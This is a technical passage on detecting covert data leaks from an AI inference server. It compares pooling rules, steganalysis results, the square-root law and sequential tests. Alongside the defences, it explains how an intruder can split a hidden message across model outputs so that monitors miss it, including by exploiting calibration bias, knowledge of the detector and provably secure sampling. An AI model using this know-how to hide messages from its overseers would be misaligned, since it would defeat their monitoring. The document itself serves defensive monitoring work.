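| Share above the benign 99th percentile | 1.4 (18%) | 5.6 (over 99%) | 2.0 (34%) |
| Maximum | 1% | 71% | over 99% |

The best pooling rule is different for each attacker, and every rule does poorly against at least one of them. The maximum is useless against the evenly spread attack because it flags that attack about as often as it flags a benign window. The mean catches the same attack almost every time.

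The 90th percentile is never the best choice in this table. It is a compromise between the first two attackers and is almost completely insensitive to the third. A provider that chose it over the mean because it sounded more sensitive to outliers would do worse against the attacker with the most extreme outliers.

None of the four rules reliably catches an attack whose evidence is both rare and weak. If the third attacker raised the scores of the same 20 outputs by 2.5 instead of 6, the maximum would catch about 23% of the attacks, and the other three rules would do worse.

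### Higher Criticism

A counting rule needs a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on the attack. Higher Criticism tries all cutoffs. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey. He told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would have produced about 12.5. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) turned Tukey's remark into a general test.

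The test uses p-values. The p-value of a score is the probability that a benign score would be at least as high, so a suspicious output has a small one. At each level $\alpha$, the test compares the share of p-values at or below $\alpha$ with the share expected by chance, which is $\alpha$ itself. It then takes the largest standardised excess:

$$HC = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \sqrt{n}\;\frac{(\text{share of p-values} \le \alpha)-\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

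For the psychologist, the excess at the 5% level is about −0.4, so the results were slightly worse than chance.

Searching every cutoff gives benign traffic more chances to look suspicious, but the effect is small. In benign windows the statistic is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which is 2.3 for a million scores and 2.5 for ten billion. An approximation from Donoho and Jin puts the 1% threshold for a window of 10,000 at about 4.2. If the search covers levels from $1/n$ to one half, the largest expected excesses for the three attackers in the table are about 4, 11 and 20. Higher Criticism would therefore almost always catch the second and third attackers, but it would catch the first only about half the time, while the mean catches that attacker nearly every time.

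Donoho and Jin show that for weak signals, if the altered scores centre on $\mu$, the most revealing cutoff is near $2\mu$ rather than $\mu$. Far out in the tail, $Q(x)$ behaves roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. As the cutoff $t$ rises, the attack's excess therefore shrinks like $e^{-(t-\mu)^2/2}$, while the benign noise, which is the square root of a count, shrinks like $e^{-t^2/4}$. The ratio of excess to noise is largest at $t=2\mu$. Both kinds of score are rare there, but the altered ones are less outnumbered than they are near $\mu$.

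In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores were raised by 2.04. The mean has a z-value of only 2.0, and the maximum would catch about 17% of attacks, while a count of scores above 3.5 has a z-value of 4.7. The evidence lies between the bulk of the scores, which largely determines the mean, and the very top, which determines the maximum.

#### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin also worked out how weak an attack can be before every rule fails. They wrote the fraction of altered scores as $\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}$ and the shift as $\mu=\sqrt{2r\ln n}$. A larger $\beta$ means a rarer signal and a larger $r$ a stronger one. In a window of 10,000, $\beta=\tfrac12$ means 100 altered outputs, $\beta=\tfrac34$ means 10, and $\beta=1$ means a single one. As $n$ grows, detection becomes possible if $r$ exceeds

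$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \bigl(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\bigr)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

Even a test that uses the true values of $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ would fail below this detection boundary, while Higher Criticism succeeds above it without using either value. The maximum does equally well when $\beta$ is at least $\tfrac34$, but it needs a larger shift when $\beta$ is lower and altered outputs are more common. If 250 of a million scores are altered, the boundary is at a shift of 1.66 for Higher Criticism and 1.93 for the maximum.

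These results describe the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, and may not hold even when $n$ is very large. Donoho and Jin calculated an example with $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $r=0.05$, which is above the boundary. Even with ten billion scores, the expected excess at the best cutoff was 2.29, less than the 2.50 typical of benign data. A provider should treat the boundary as a guide to which rules suit which attacks, and test its actual power by simulation.

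#### Practical weaknesses

The smallest p-value in the window can dominate the statistic. In a benign window, that p-value alone has about a 1% chance of pushing the statistic to 10 or more, so a strict false-alarm limit would require a very high threshold. Donoho and Jin recommend a variant that ignores cutoffs below $1/n$. It loses little, because when signals are weak, the useful evidence is not among the most extreme scores.

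The test also depends on knowing the benign distribution, as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out. A provider has to estimate it from calibration traffic. To assign a p-value of 1 in 10,000 reliably, the provider needs far more than 10,000 benign scores. If the estimated tail is thinner than the real one, benign outputs will look like a sparse attack.

The scores need not be normally distributed. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the optimality result to a wide class of distributions. Donoho and Jin applied the test to a listener who searches the radio spectrum for covert messages, where a few frequencies carry slightly more power than usual and the sender may keep changing which ones. The listener can conclude that someone is transmitting without finding the frequencies, just as a monitor could conclude that a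 server is leaking data without identifying any altered response.

The Berk-Jones test measures the excess at each cutoff slightly differently from Higher Criticism but has the same detection boundary. According to *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019), it appears to do better than Higher Criticism on samples of realistic size.

### Running several rules at once

The provider can also run several simple rules side by side and raise an alarm if any of them fires. Four rules with a 1% false-alarm rate each could together raise false alarms in up to 4% of windows. To keep the total at or below 1%, the provider can set each rule's false-alarm rate to 0.25%. This limit holds however strongly the four results are correlated.

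The stricter thresholds reduce power only slightly. The mean's threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.81 standard deviations, and its power against the evenly spread attack falls from 99.6% to 98.6%. The maximum's threshold rises from 4.75 to about 5.03, which makes no practical difference against 20 outputs raised by 6. Run together at a total false-alarm rate of 1%, the four rules in the table would catch each of the three attackers at least 98% of the time, and no single rule in the table comes close to that.

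The detection rate also falls slowly as the provider adds rules. With a thousand rules, the mean would still catch 77% of the evenly spread attacks. But the provider has to choose its rules before it sees the window, because an analyst who tries rules until one fires, and then reports only that one, doesn't know the false-alarm rate.

Since using several rules has only a small downside, a provider that does not know its attacker has little reason to rely on just one. It should still avoid adding rules without a specific reason, because each rule needs its own calibration and a badly calibrated one can use up the entire false-alarm allowance.

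### Fisher's method and the independence assumption

Another way to hedge is to choose a rule that gives extra weight to high scores without ignoring the rest. In the 1930s Ronald Fisher proposed adding up the logarithms of the p-values:

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

If all $n$ scores are benign and independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. The logarithm gives high scores much more weight than the mean does. Relative to the benign average, a score of 6 adds about seven times as much to $F$ as a score of 2, compared with three times as much to the mean.

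Fisher's method has z-values of about 4.6, 4.5 and 4.0 against the three attackers in the table, and it would catch them roughly 99%, 98% and 95% of the time. This even performance fits the advice of a textbook quoted in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), which prefers Fisher's method when nothing points to a particular alternative. Another reviewer in the same bibliography prefers adding z-scores, which is the mean rule when scores are normal. Both agree that the best method depends on the alternative.

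Fisher's method also misses some attacks. Donoho and Jin proved that in large samples it fails if far fewer than $\sqrt n$ scores are altered and none is raised by more than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For 10,000 scores, those limits are 100 outputs and a shift of 4.3. Fisher's method catches the third attacker only because a shift of 6 is above the limit. With 20 outputs raised by 2.5, the z-value drops to 0.9.

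A more serious problem is that Fisher's method and the mean both rely on noise cancelling out, which requires the scores to be independent. If the average correlation between pairs of scores is $\bar\rho$, the variance of their sum grows by a factor of $1+(n-1)\bar\rho$. With 10,000 scores, a correlation of 0.001 multiplies the variance by 11. A provider that ignored this correlation and kept the threshold at 2.33 would get false alarms in about 24% of windows instead of 1%. A driver update that slightly shifts every score on a server could easily cause a correlation of that size.

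Calibrating on whole windows helps because the pooled scores from real benign windows already reflect the correlation. The threshold then gives the intended false-alarm rate, but the test loses power. Another remedy is to pool in two steps. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first record whether each response contains a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were at least a certain distance apart, then accumulate these yes-or-no results over responses. Tokens within a response can depend on each other in any way without distorting the false-alarm rate, but the number of mismatches in each response is lost.

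### Rules that allow any dependence

Some rules need no assumption about dependence. The simplest is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by $n$. It is the maximum rule with a slightly stricter threshold. It loses power when the scores are strongly dependent. For example, if 10,000 scores were 100 independent values repeated 100 times each, its false-alarm rate would be 0.01% instead of the intended 1%.

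*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) collects similar guarantees for other rules. Twice the average p-value is a valid p-value under any dependence, and so is the geometric mean multiplied by $e$ (about 2.72). By an older result, the 10th percentile of the p-values is also valid when multiplied by 10.

The last of these corresponds to the 90th percentile of the scores, and it shows how much harder the guarantee makes detection. To raise an alarm at the 1% level, a tenth of all outputs would need p-values below 0.001, and none of the three attackers comes close. The evenly spread attack lowers the geometric mean of the p-values from about 0.37 to 0.35, and multiplying by $e$ gives 0.95, which is no evidence of an attack. Pooling can turn many weak traces into strong evidence only if the provider knows something about how benign scores depend on each other.

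E-values make the same trade-off easier to see. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average under benign conditions is at most 1. It can be read as the amount returned by a bet of 1 against the hypothesis that traffic is benign. A provider can set its threshold at 100, which benign traffic will reach at most 1% of the time.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on each other, and that averaging is essentially the only useful rule that treats all inputs alike. If the e-values are independent, the provider can multiply them instead. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that p-values, by contrast, are easy to combine when independent but hard to combine when dependent.

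A natural e-value for a score $s$ is the likelihood ratio $e^{\mu s-\mu^2/2}$, where $\mu$ is the assumed shift. Against the evenly spread attack, each of the 10,000 e-values is close to 1. Their product is typically about 270,000, which is overwhelming evidence, but their average is 1.0025. Against the 20 outputs raised by 6, the average is typically above 100,000, but the product is practically zero because a typical benign output multiplies it by $e^{-18}$. Multiplying e-values therefore behaves like taking the mean of the scores, and averaging them behaves more like taking the maximum.

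Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues track seven events, each with a different minimum gap between the leading tokens. The events overlap heavily, so they average the evidence across the seven, and they multiply it from one response to the next. The average is always at least a seventh of the evidence from the best event alone. If an attack affects only one event, that event's evidence has to reach 1,400 for the average to reach the usual threshold of 200. Averaging means nobody has to guess whether the intruder will cause many small disagreements or a few large ones.

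### Tests on faulty servers

The best experimental evidence on pooling rules for replay scores comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who studied faults such as compressed weights and sampling bugs rather than attackers. Only an attacker can choose how to spread activity across outputs, but the faults they tested happened to spread very differently from one another, which makes them a useful comparison.

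One test of pooling rules used three models, with up to about 800,000 generated tokens per configuration. Each token was scored with the Token-DiFR margin, the gap between the served token and the one that the seed prescribes. The margins were capped at various high percentiles of honest scores, then averaged over random batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens. The rules were compared by the area under the curve of power against false-alarm rate, restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%. On this scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

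Compressed weights disturb many tokens slightly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging scores across tokens detected 4-bit weights with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 from 100 tokens and 1.00 from 1,000. Averaging needed about 10,000 tokens to reach 1.00 for a milder fault, storing part of the working memory in 8-bit precision.

The best cap depended on the fault. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for compression, while clipping at the 99.999th was better for rare bugs. A good choice could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. This is expected because a low cap reduces noise, which helps when the evidence is spread across many tokens, but also removes evidence concentrated in a few high scores.

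For the rare bugs, Karvonen and colleagues made the sampler pick uniformly at random from the 2 or the 32 most likely tokens 1% of the time. Averaging detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest traffic from several hardware setups as the baseline, averaging did worse than cross-entropy on the 32-token version and failed on the 2-token version. They then tried a rule that set every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest traffic to zero, capped the rest, and averaged the result, which is close to counting the scores above a very high cutoff. With 10,000 tokens, this rule separated the 2-token bug from honest traffic perfectly.

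Their published score distributions suggest why. The average finite margin was 0.02 on an honest server with an older GPU but less than 0.005 on the buggy one, so the average made the honest server look more suspicious. The buggy server was distinguishable by its higher share of tokens that the verifier's filters would have discarded, 0.31% compared with 0.11% on the honest server. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, that means about 31 such tokens instead of 11, an excess of roughly six standard deviations.

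The same distributions show that two standard rules, the 90th percentile and the maximum, would be useless when applied to the margins of individual tokens. More than 90% of tokens match on replay in almost every configuration, so the 90th percentile of the margin is zero for honest servers and for all the faulty ones except those with the wrong seed. The maximum would usually be at the cap even for the honest server with the older GPU, because a batch of 5,000 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one that the filters discard. To use either rule, a provider has to apply it to a different unit, such as the average margin of each response.

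Karvonen and colleagues recommend monitoring several pooling rules in parallel, each suited to a different kind of failure. Their results probably overstate how well the rules would work in deployment. They drew tokens at random from the whole dataset, which breaks up the clusters of mismatches that occur within real responses. They also trained each detector on examples of the fault it had to find, which a provider facing an unknown intruder does not have.

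## How an attacker can divide a secret among many outputs

An intruder, unlike a sampling bug, can choose how to divide a message among a server's outputs. Researchers who study messages hidden in pictures have worked on this choice since 2006, when Andrew Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* addressed both hiding and detection. Batch steganography spreads one hidden message over many covers, the innocent-looking objects that carry it. Pooled steganalysis runs a detector on every object in a set and combines the results to decide whether the set hides anything. A provider that pools suspicion scores over a window of responses is doing pooled steganalysis on text.

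### A few full pictures or many nearly empty ones

Ker imagines a criminal who hides data in the pictures on a computer, which investigators then seize. If the investigators test each picture separately, they will get some positive results even on an innocent person's computer, so they have to combine the results. The criminal has to decide whether to hide a little data in every picture or a lot in a few.

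In Ker's model, the message takes up a share $B$ of the combined capacity of $n$ pictures. The criminal uses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pictures and fills each to a proportion $p$ of its capacity, so $\varepsilon p = B$. With 1,000 pictures and $B = 1\%$, the criminal could fill every picture to 1% of its capacity or fill ten pictures completely. The detector estimates how full each picture is. Ker assumes that hiding data adds $p$ to the estimate and leaves the detector's random error unchanged.

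The simplest of Ker's pooling rules counts the pictures with an estimate above zero. About half of innocent pictures are counted, because the errors are symmetric. With the heavy-tailed errors that Ker used for calculations, filling all 1,000 pictures to 1% would add about 290 positive estimates, 18 times the standard deviation of the count. Filling ten pictures completely would add only five, well within chance variation, so against this rule the criminal should fill as few pictures as possible.

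If the investigators average the estimates, how the criminal divides the message makes no difference, because the average rises by $B$ either way. Ker's third rule, a generalised likelihood ratio test, fits $\varepsilon$ and $p$ to the estimates and measures how much better the best fit is than assuming no message. Against this test, the criminal should spread a very small message evenly and concentrate a larger one. In Ker's calculations, the best strategy switched directly from one extreme to the other.

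Ker tested the rules on 14,000 photographs, in sets of up to 4,000, with messages written into the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. The average generally did best, although the likelihood ratio test seemed likely to do better on larger sets. The attacker's best strategy against the likelihood ratio test was still to concentrate the message, even at the smallest message size tested, 0.1% of capacity.

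Ker warned that concentration cannot be the best reply to every rule. For example, a rule that counts the estimates above 1 catches completely filled pictures and almost nothing else. When the investigators can choose the cutoff, the problem becomes a game, because the best cutoff depends on how the criminal spreads the message, and the best way to spread the message depends on the cutoff. Ker studied this game in *Batch steganography and the threshold game* (2007) and, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Content-Adaptive Steganography*, concluded that the criminal should either spread the message as thinly as possible or concentrate it as much as possible.

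A defender has reason to combine the mean suspicion score with a rule that flags extreme scores. That rule makes it riskier for an attacker to concentrate the secret in a few outputs, which pushes the attacker towards spreading it evenly, the strategy the mean works best at detecting.

### Spreading by capacity

Real covers differ in how much they can hide. A busy photograph can hide more than a photograph of a clear sky. A poem can hide more than a list of capital cities, because at many points in a poem several next words are plausible. An attacker who knows this can put more of the message in the covers that can hide more.

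| Spreading strategy | Effect on the scores | Rule suited to it | Rule that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in a few outputs | A few scores rise a lot | Maximum, or a count above a very high cutoff | Count above the median |
| Even across all outputs | Every score rises slightly | Mean | Maximum |
| In proportion to capacity | Scores rise where there is room | Weighted mean | Maximum |

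The weighted mean weights each score by the rise the monitor expects an attack to cause in it. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) shows that this is the most powerful rule when the scores are independent and normally distributed and the monitor knows the expected rises. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 responses have room for hidden data, and an attack raises each of those scores by 0.1 standard deviations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the plain mean has a z-value of 2.0 and catches the attack about 37% of the time. The weighted mean ignores the other 8,000 responses, which raises the z-value to 4.5 and the detection rate to about 98%.

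A provider that replays responses can estimate these weights, because the replay shows how close the leading tokens were at every position. But the attacker can also adjust the amounts so that every score rises equally. The best weights are then equal, so the weighted mean is the same as the ordinary mean.

### The square-root law

Suppose the attacker hides part of the message in each of $n$ outputs and raises every score by $\delta$ standard deviations, so that the mean's z-value is $z = \delta\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who wants to keep $z$ below some tolerable value $z_0$ must keep $\delta$ below $z_0/\sqrt n$, so each output has to carry less as the number of outputs grows. If a rise of $\delta$ corresponds to $c\,\delta$ hidden bits, the total payload is at most

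$$n \times c\,\frac{z_0}{\sqrt n} = c\,z_0\sqrt{n}.$$

This is the square-root law, by which quadrupling the number of outputs only doubles the number of bits the attacker can hide. Suppose $c$ is 100 bits and the attacker accepts a z-value of 1, which means about a 9% chance of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. With 10,000 outputs, the attacker can hide one bit in each, for a total of 10,000 bits. With 40,000 outputs, the limit is half a bit each, or 20,000 bits in total. With a million outputs, it is a tenth of a bit each, or 100,000 bits in total.

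The square-root limit also applies when the attacker concentrates the message in a few outputs. If altering an output raises its suspicion score by a fixed amount $\mu$, the attacker can alter at most $z_0\sqrt n/\mu$ of the $n$ outputs before the mean score reaches the same z-value, $z_0$. A monitor that pools over longer and longer windows will therefore eventually catch an attacker who leaks at a constant rate per output.

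Ker's experiments fit the law well. Detection was possible but unreliable for 10 pictures filled to an average of 1%, for 100 filled to 0.3%, and for 1,000 filled to 0.1%. Those messages would fill 0.1, 0.3 and 1 picture respectively. Each tenfold increase in the number of pictures therefore allowed a message about three times as large, which is close to the factor of 3.2 (the square root of 10) expected from the law.

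Averaging suspicion scores is a weaker test when the scores have heavy tails. In Ker's photographs, the detector's errors had such heavy tails that their theoretical variance was infinite. The average of such errors converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and by Ker's formula the hidden payload could grow as about $n^{0.62}$. An attacker with four times as many outputs could then hide about 2.4 times as much data. The other two rules kept the square-root limit, and a provider that prefers the mean can clip the scores before averaging them.

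### When the payload grows faster

The derivation assumes that the provider knows the benign average exactly. Ker's detector was nearly unbiased on the 14,000 photographs, with an average estimate of 0.00018 when nothing was hidden. On some other kinds of picture, such as colour images that had never been compressed, the average was 0.005 or more. A bias of 0.005 looks the same as a message that fills 0.5% of every picture, so the pooled tests produced many false alarms on large sets.

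Ker suggests training the detector on the right kind of picture, or allowing for the largest plausible bias when setting the threshold. That allowance lets an attacker shift the average score slightly without being detected, however many outputs the provider pools. Suppose a provider knows its benign average only to within 0.002 standard deviations. Beyond about 250,000 outputs, chance variation in the mean is smaller than that uncertainty, and further pooling hardly helps. An attacker who keeps the shift within 0.002 standard deviations can then leak the same small amount in every output, and the total grows in proportion to $n$.

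Even with perfect calibration, the law does not apply to an attacker whose outputs have exactly the benign distribution. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that such hiding is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their scheme, the sender uses a key shared with the recipient to choose among unaltered covers that the honest source might have produced. To anyone without the key, the results are computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, so $\delta$ is effectively zero for any monitor with realistic computing power.

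Each block of the cover carries about one bit, or at worst about half a bit once the sender adds protection against errors, so four times as many outputs can carry a secret four times as long. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) makes the same distinction, with capacity growing as the square root of the amount of cover for imperfect systems and linearly for perfect ones.

The proof requires that the sender can draw fresh, independent samples from the honest source, given everything sent so far. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions because a human author, for instance, can't write many independent versions of the same email. In a later version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that any secure scheme needs some ability to sample from the source. This requirement gives a provider little protection, since a language model can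 draw such samples and an intruder on the inference server controls the model.

Many practical attackers would fall between the two cases. *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2024) found that if the sender used a detector to decide how much to hide in each picture, the payload could grow as $n^{0.85}$, where $n$ is the number of pictures, up to at least tens of thousands of pictures. A fair share of the pictures barely changed the detector's score even when they were full. A larger set contains more of these pictures, so the sender can use them first.

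This depends on the sender knowing in which covers the monitor can't detect hidden data. Dworetzky and Fridrich tested four detectors, three neural networks and one older design based on hand-built features, on sets of 16 to 4,096 pictures. They held the average of the false-alarm and miss rates at 20% and measured how the payload grew with the number of pictures. When the sender and monitor used the same detector, and the sender tried to raise every score equally, the payload grew as the number of pictures to the power of about 0.8, so four times as many pictures could carry about three times as much secret data.

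When the sender planned with the older detector and the monitor used a neural network, the exponent fell to between 0.50 and 0.66. A greedier sender, who completely filled the pictures that the older detector rated safest, got exponents of only 0.13 to 0.40, which is worse than spreading the message uniformly. Knowing only the general type of detector still helped, since a sender who planned with one neural network against another got exponents of 0.64 to 0.83. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise monitors to keep their detectors secret and different from anything the sender is likely to have.

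### What a fixed seed changes

A monitor that ignores the sampling seed cannot catch an attacker who matches the model's own probabilities. In the earlier example, the attacker would pick "sat", "lay" and "ran" in their usual proportions but use the message to choose which word appears each time.

Replay with the logged seed replaces that distribution with a much narrower one, which Rinberg and colleagues call the fixed-seed posterior distribution. Only numerical noise is still random. With the seed in the example and rounding errors of 0.1 on each logit, "lay" has a probability of about 64%, "sat" about 36% and "ran" practically zero. Because "lay" and "sat" are nearly tied, the intruder can still encode almost a full bit at this position. At most positions, the prescribed token leads by a wide margin, so the intruder has no alternative to choose.

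A scheme that matches a distribution exactly can carry at most as many bits as the distribution's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. Karvonen and colleagues measured an average cross-entropy on honest Llama 3.1 8B responses that corresponds to about 0.7 bits per token. When they replayed the same model, about 1% of tokens mismatched. If each position had a single alternative token, mismatches at that rate could carry at most about 0.08 bits per token, or a ninth as much. The true figure should be lower still, because mismatches are concentrated at near-ties.

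Matching the narrower distribution is also harder because the intruder would have to reproduce how often honest servers mismatch at each gap size and how the mismatches cluster within a response. Mismatches are measured against the verifier's calculation, which the intruder may not be able to repeat exactly.

Exact matching is still possible in principle. An intruder who knew the seed and could imitate the noise perfectly could let the message decide some of the near-ties, as often as rounding would have decided them. The total leaked would again grow in proportion to the number of outputs. Replay makes the leak per output much smaller, but the square-root law still wouldn't limit a perfect imitator. The provider can shrink this channel further by making its servers more deterministic, because the amount of benign noise limits how much the channel can carry.

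### Pooling rules learned from examples

A provider could also train a pooling rule on simulated attacks. Rémi Cogranne concluded in 2015 that a monitor that does not know the spreading strategy should average the scores. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol, 2019) tested whether a rule trained on several strategies could do better than averaging.

The experiment used 10,000 greyscale JPEG photographs, half of them to train a detector that estimates how much data a picture hides. The rest went into sets of 2 to 200 pictures. Some sets hid nothing, and others carried a message averaging 0.1 bits per coefficient (the numbers that a JPEG file stores instead of pixels). The messages were spread using six strategies. One filled as few pictures as possible, one put the same amount in every picture, and one put the same amount in half of them. The other three took account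 of the pictures' content. One treated the whole set as a single large picture, one made each picture contribute equally to the statistical evidence, and one distorted each picture equally.

The learned rule turns the scores in a set into a smoothed histogram with 100 bins. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then learns a weight for each bin and adds up the weighted contents. The mean is a special case in which the weights increase linearly with the score. Learned weights can take other shapes, such as a sharp rise at scores that are common in attacks and rare otherwise.

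Zakaria and colleagues compared four rules. One was trained on all six strategies, without information about which one was in use. Another, which they called clairvoyant, was trained on the same strategy it was tested on. The other two were the mean and the maximum, with thresholds tuned across all six strategies.

Error here is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates. Averaged over set sizes, the rule trained on all six strategies had an error about 2 percentage points lower than the mean and maximum rules. It came within about 0.8 points of the clairvoyant rule. So a defender could get most of the benefit of knowing the attacker's strategy by knowing a list of strategies that included it.

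How the attacker spread the message mattered more than this. With clairvoyant pooling, the monitor almost always caught the two strategies that left some pictures empty, provided the set had 10 or more pictures. The strategy that equalised the evidence was the hardest to detect, and the error approached zero only in sets of about 100. Spreading the message evenly fell in between, presumably because the same amount of data is easier to detect in a plain picture than in a busy one.

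The gain from learning is modest, and these tests probably overstate it. Zakaria and colleagues tested the rule only on strategies it was trained on, and they trained it for a fixed set size and average payload. The general rule detected two of the six strategies better than the clairvoyant rule did, so the clairvoyant results are not an upper limit on performance. A provider also needs a very low false-alarm rate, and an average of false alarms and misses is a poor measure of performance at such rates. A learned rule seems worth adding to a set of simple rules, but the evidence is too weak to justify replacing them.

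### Looking for the user who differs

All of these rules compare a window with a benign distribution that the provider must know in advance. Ker and Tomáš Pevný developed an alternative that compares users with one another. It is meant for cases where many people each send many pictures and at most a few of those people are hiding data.

The method describes each picture with a list of statistics that hidden data tends to disturb. It then measures the distance between every pair of users by comparing their whole collections of pictures, so a small change that is consistent across a collection can affect the distance. It ranks the users by how isolated they are. An early version sorted users into clusters, which worked for 13 cameras but not on real-world data.

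*Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* (Ker and Pevný, 2012) replaced the clustering with the local outlier factor, which roughly compares how far a user is from the nearest other users with how far those neighbours are from their own. If the typical distances are 0.5 for the user and 0.1 for the neighbours, the factor is about 5. A user in the middle of a crowd gets about 1. Because the comparison is local, a user can belong to a small or loosely scattered group without looking suspicious.

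In *The Steganographer is the Outlier*, Ker and Pevný (2014) tested a method for finding a user who hides data in pictures. They used pictures from a social networking site, with up to 4,000 users who each sent up to 200 pictures. The method could pick out one user who hid a moderate amount of data from among thousands of innocent users. Ker and Pevný stress that it has to cope with unknown hiding parameters and natural differences between innocent users, which laboratory tests usually avoid.

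The method's main advantage for a provider is that changes affecting all users or servers equally cancel out. A software update that shifts the average score of all 100 servers by the same amount could make a fixed threshold useless, but it leaves the distances between servers largely unchanged. The provider also needs no examples of the attack. It does need enough comparable users or servers, so the method cannot help with a single suspect examined alone.

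Some user or server always ranks as the most isolated, even when nobody is exfiltrating anything, so the provider still has to decide how much isolation to treat as suspicious. The most isolated user may be the only one writing in a rare language, and the most isolated server may be the only one with a new graphics processor. An attacker who has compromised every server in the same way produces no outlier. Colluding accounts that behave alike can also evade a method that compares each account with its closest neighbours, because those neighbours include the other colluding accounts.

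## Accumulating evidence over time at a fixed false-alarm rate

An attacker who leaks slowly enough can stay below the threshold of any single window. A provider therefore wants to accumulate evidence over weeks or months, while checking it after every response to stop fast attacks early. Ordinary tests do not allow this because their false-alarm rate applies to a single look at a window of preset size.

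### Why repeated checks flag benign traffic

False alarms from separate windows add up, as the earlier example of a weekly test showed. Pooling all responses since the first day and repeating the test after each new one only slows this, because successive totals overlap. The first 100 responses make up only 1% of the total after 10,000, so the test at 10,000 is nearly independent of the test at 100, and the test at a million is nearly independent of both. Over enough of these tests, the total for benign traffic eventually crosses any threshold that stays a fixed number of standard deviations above the average.

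*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on web experiments, ran simulations of users who stop a test as soon as its p-value drops below a fixed level. In theory, their false-alarm probability approaches 100% as data accumulate. After 10,000 observations, it was more than twice the intended rate, even under a more cautious stopping rule that is common in practice. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in simulated surveys. Checking an ordinary test after every 10 respondents pushed the false-positive rate far above the intended 5%, while a test designed for continuous checking kept it below 5%.

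The threshold therefore has to rise over time. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) shows that a test of unlimited length cannot keep a constant requirement for significance, although it can come arbitrarily close. A provider could, for example, divide a lifetime false-alarm allowance of 1% among all future days, giving day $k$ a share proportional to $1/k^2$. By the end of the first year, a single day's share is about one in 22 million, and the threshold for the daily mean has risen from 2.5 to 5.3 standard deviations. This keeps the lifetime false-alarm rate at 1%, but evidence does not carry over from one day to the next, so a leak too faint to detect in one day remains undetected.

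### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test that carries evidence forward. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability density of a score $x$ in benign traffic and $f_1(x)$ its density during an attack. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the scores so far and raises an alarm when the product is large enough:

$$M_n = \prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{f_1(x_j)}{f_0(x_j)}, \qquad \text{alarm when } M_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

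The probability that benign traffic ever triggers this alarm is at most $\alpha$, however long the monitor runs. This follows from Ville's inequality, because under benign traffic the product $M_n$ behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair games. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 dollars would have more than 1 dollar on average, which is impossible in fair games.

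During an attack, the logarithm of $M_n$ grows by an average of $D$ per output. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The logarithm has to reach $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so

$$\text{average delay} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that for independent and identically distributed observations, no test with a lifetime false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ can have an average delay shorter than $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$.

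If scores are normally distributed and an attack raises each one by $\mu$ standard deviations, then $D=\mu^2/2$, so a rise of 0.05 standard deviations gives $D = 0.00125$. With a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1%, Wald's test detects this rise after about 3,700 outputs on average. A test of the mean score over a fixed window needs about 8,700 outputs for 99% power, and its 1% false-alarm rate covers only that one window. Reducing the lifetime false-alarm rate of Wald's test to 0.1% adds about 1,800 outputs to its average delay.

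The test's weakness is that the provider has to choose $f_1$ by assuming how strong the attack is. If it designs the test for a rise of $\mu$ and the real rise is $m$, the logarithm grows on average by $\mu m-\mu^2/2$ per output, which is negative when $m$ is less than half of $\mu$. With a test designed for a rise of 0.05, a steady leak that raises scores by 0.02 would therefore count as evidence of honesty, and that evidence would accumulate as the leak continued.

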